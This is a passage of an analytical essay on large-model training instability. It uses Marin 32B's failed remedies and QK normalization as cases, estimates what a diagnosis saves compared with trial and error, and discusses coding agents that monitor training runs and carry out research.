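The best comparison between the two approaches comes from Marin's 32-billion-parameter run in 2025, because the team tried a series of remedies on the same failing model. One researcher kept the run going all summer while working mostly on other projects, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

| Remedy | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
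| Clip gradients at 0.2 instead of 1.0 | From about step 56,400 | Spikes continued |
| Clip updates far above their recent average | From about step 72,200 | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Skip abnormal updates altogether | During the same phase | Spikes continued |
| Rebuild the optimizer's stored state | Restart from step 80,000 | Stable for a few thousand steps, then new spikes |
| Switch to Muon | Restart from step 80,000 | Looked better at first, then the loss climbed |
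| Add QK normalization | Restart from step 80,000 | Spikes stopped |

The Marin team did take measurements inside the model. According to its retrospective, the gradient norm was usually about 0.2, and much larger values often came before a spike. Together with the large weight updates, these values gave the team a reliable warning that training was about to go wrong. With its first three remedies, the team tried to stop the harmful step. But a large update doesn't show which part of the model is responsible.

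The team concluded that the problem lay in the attention layers only after restarts and a new optimizer failed. A practical team solved the problem by working through a list of known remedies, without its own diagnosis, which supports the case for trial and error.

A diagnosis can lead people to use a fix that already exists. QK normalization was on the list partly because Google had measured exploding logits in 2023 and shown that the fix worked. The formula had been public since 2020, but it became common only after large runs gave engineers a reason to think they needed it. Even then, Marin left it out at first, which the team blames on "some hubris" after its smooth earlier runs.

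This experiment was fairly clean. The new version had the same number of layers, width and number of heads as the old one, and differed only in the normalization of queries and keys. The failed restarts began from the same checkpoint, so the spikes were unlikely to have stopped on their own. Other evidence for QK normalization is harder to interpret. Sebastian Raschka points out in *QK-Norm* that the OLMo 2 team also moved its normalization layers, so it is hard to say which change made training smoother.

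It remains uncertain whether QK normalization was necessary. The successful restart also warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps, and nobody repeated the comparison with another random seed. The Marin team had little time to tune Muon, and its retrospective doesn't list a lower learning rate, one of the oldest cures for instability, among the remedies. The team also notes that the Llama 3 team seems to have trained much larger models without QK normalization, so better settings might have been enough.

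The experiment also weakens the claim that late failures always take too much compute to fix by trial and error. Reaching step 80,000 had taken about 2.7 trillion tokens, but the team tested each remedy from a saved checkpoint and usually knew within a few thousand steps whether it had failed. A test of 2,000 steps is only 2.5% of the training that came before it. This approach works for remedies that a team can add to an existing model, but less well for changes that have to be present from the beginning, such as an optimizer meant to stop outliers from forming.

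### What a diagnosis saves

Finding the cause first is worthwhile when it takes less work than the tests it saves. Suppose a team has 20 possible remedies and exactly one works. Testing them one at a time in random order takes 10.5 tests on average. If a correct diagnosis rules out all but two, the average falls to 1.5, which saves nine tests.

The value of those nine tests depends on the model. The table considers hypothetical faults, using Karpathy's figure of $73 for a small model and DeepSeek-V3's rental cost of $5.576 million for a large one.

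| Kind of test | Cost of one test | 10.5 tests | 1.5 tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run of a small model | $73 | $767 | $110 | $657 |
| Large model, 5% of a run from a checkpoint | $279,000 | $2.9 million | $420,000 | $2.5 million |
| Large model, from the start to the halfway point | $2.8 million | $29 million | $4.2 million | $25 million |

For the small model, a diagnosis is worth it only if it costs less than $657, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time. For the large one, a team of researchers could spend months looking for the cause and still save money. This fits what people have done reasonably well. Speedrunners and autoresearch agents rely on a score, while teams with failing large runs tend to plot activations and logits.

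A diagnosis doesn't have to be certain. If it is wrong, the team wastes two tests and then needs 9.5 more on average to find the answer among the other 18 remedies. With a diagnosis that has a 50% chance of being right, the average is

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 11.5 = 6.5 tests

That still saves four tests. The saving disappears only when the chance of being right falls to 10%, which is the chance of being right when picking two of the 20 remedies at random.

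Trial and error can also be more systematic than this. Suppose one of 64 groups of values causes an 8-bit run to fail. The team can switch 32 groups back to 16 bits, see whether the loss recovers, and then keep halving the set that contains the fault. This takes six tests, compared with an average of about 32 if the team checks the groups one by one, and it doesn't require looking at any activations. But the method works only if there is a single fault in one place, and DeepSeek-V4's engineers suspected that outliers and routing were making each other worse.

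The other way to cut the cost is to test on a small-scale proxy, which moves the tests from the table's expensive rows to its cheap one. The two approaches depend on each other, because a small model and a large one can diverge for different reasons, and their loss curves may not show this. Wortsman and colleagues therefore plotted the maximum attention logit as well as the loss in two models whose sizes differed by a factor of about a thousand. The logits grew in the same way in both, so engineers could test fixes on the small model with more confidence that the results would apply to the large one.

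### Which fixes would have come anyway

QK normalization would almost certainly have been developed without the discoveries about internal activations. A translation team published it in 2020, Microsoft used a similar formula for image models in 2021, and Google's version came out of its own investigation. Because these teams reached nearly the same design for different reasons, probably no single paper was essential. Google's measurements probably brought forward the use of QK normalization in large models, perhaps by a year or two, but a training team made those measurements.

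Gates would probably have come too, since Qwen was comparing existing designs and might have chosen the same gate for its lower loss, even without the explanation of idle heads. It is less certain that GatedNorm would have been developed, because a team that saw outliers only as a nuisance would have had less reason to give a model another way to rescale its activations.

Outlier-free training is the fix most plausibly credited to safety research. Without the Anthropic study, a similar method might still have arrived, though later or in a less complete form, since Ahmadian and colleagues and He and colleagues also linked outliers to how models are trained. Outlier-free training has also had little effect on AI progress so far. Park's largest published run used a 1.4-billion-parameter model, while NVIDIA trained a 550-billion-parameter model in 4 bits without removing the outliers.

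DeepSeek published its finer scaling, which could substitute for Smooth-SwiGLU, within three months. QK-Clip was harder to replace, but *QK-Normed MLA* later offered an alternative. In both cases the general problem had more than one solution, and the diagnosis mainly affected which one a team found first and how much computing power it wasted before finding it.

### Agents that search and agents that monitor

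AI agents are now changing how much work both approaches take. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for August to mid-October. Agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI also compares success rates over time, but cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

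Marin's experience shows that watching for a problem is easier than explaining it. But an agent with access to the logs can also compare layers, plot the maximum logit of every head and test a suspicion overnight. This kind of labour accounts for much of the cost of a diagnosis. The median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, a month would cost $72,000, about a quarter of the cost of one checkpoint test in the large-model example. Agents also make small experiments cheaper, but they can't remove the computing cost of a large one. For frontier models, they may therefore help diagnosis more than blind search.

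Any particular interpretability paper would then matter less, because a training team could produce its own explanation when it needed one. Stability problems also suit AI agents, since a program can score a run by its loss and its number of spikes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, probably in large part because of help from AI. Such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals, which often includes working out what a network computes.

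In interviews that The Rundown AI summarizes, OpenAI's own researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

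Agents could also increase the influence of published research, because they can search thousands of old papers for a remedy, including ones an engineer may never come across, such as a translation paper from 2020. But they may not make good use of those papers. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked alone for hundreds of GPU-hours, choosing experiments, writing the code and interpreting the results. The agent rediscovered several well-known findings and overturned a standard one in an unfamiliar type of model, but it failed to discover some findings that its instructions had named.
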